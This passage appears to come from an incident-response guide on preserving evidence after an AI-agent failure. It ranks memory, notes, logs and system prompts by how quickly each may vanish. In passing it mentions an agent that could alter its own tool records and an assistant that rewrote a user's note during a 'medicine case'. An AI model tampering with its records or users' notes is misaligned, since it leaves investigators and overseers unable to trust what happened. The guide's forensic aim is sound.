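Suppose an agent's container will reset in one hour, and copying its memory takes 20 minutes. A background process will rewrite the user's notes in six hours, and exporting them takes 30 minutes. The oldest useful database backup expires in 24 hours and takes eight hours to copy. Copying them in this order saves all three in 8 hours and 50 minutes. An investigator who starts with the database, perhaps because it seems the most important, loses the other two.

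Before copying anything, someone should switch off scheduled deletion and automatic resets wherever possible, which takes minutes and extends the other deadlines. For an AI agent, a sensible order would then be:

1. The running agent. Pause it and its programs without shutting anything down, then copy the memory, the files and the current context together.
2. Temporary files and existing snapshots. Some tools delete these when a task ends, or when the number of snapshots reaches a limit.
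3. Persistent memory, including the log of changes. The next conversation may overwrite a note.
4. Web pages, search results and definitions of remote tools. Their owners can change them at any moment, so if several people are available, one should start here immediately.
5. The provider's logs. Send a written request to preserve them, with the account, the times and the request identifiers. At 30 days, the deadline is later, but the provider may need time to respond.
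6. The deployer's own logs, and records from outside services such as banks and shops.
7. The system prompt, the harness build, the settings and any experiments that were on for this user.
8. Access to the model version, which may last until the developer retires it.
9. Backups and public archives.

When a report is due in two days, the first four items should be done in the first few hours, and the request to the provider should go out the same day. The last few can usually wait until after the first report, unless the company is about to release a new version. If time is short, it makes sense to skip an item that takes hours and adds little, even if it is the next to disappear.

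Investigators outside the company can do only part of this. The medicine user could export her chats and notes, save the pharmacy page and send the company a letter asking it to preserve its records. She couldn't copy the system prompt or the original request, so the letter should name both.

RFC 3227 also advises investigators not to trust the programs on an affected machine. The same advice applies to an agent that could write to its own tool records, so investigators should copy those records from outside its sandbox. Each copy needs a hash, a timestamp and the name of the person who made it, or the other side can later claim that someone changed it.

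Finally, nobody should question the assistant through the user's account until its notes have been preserved. The assistant may respond by saving a new note or rewriting an old one, as it did in the medicine case when the user mentioned her weekly schedule again in July.
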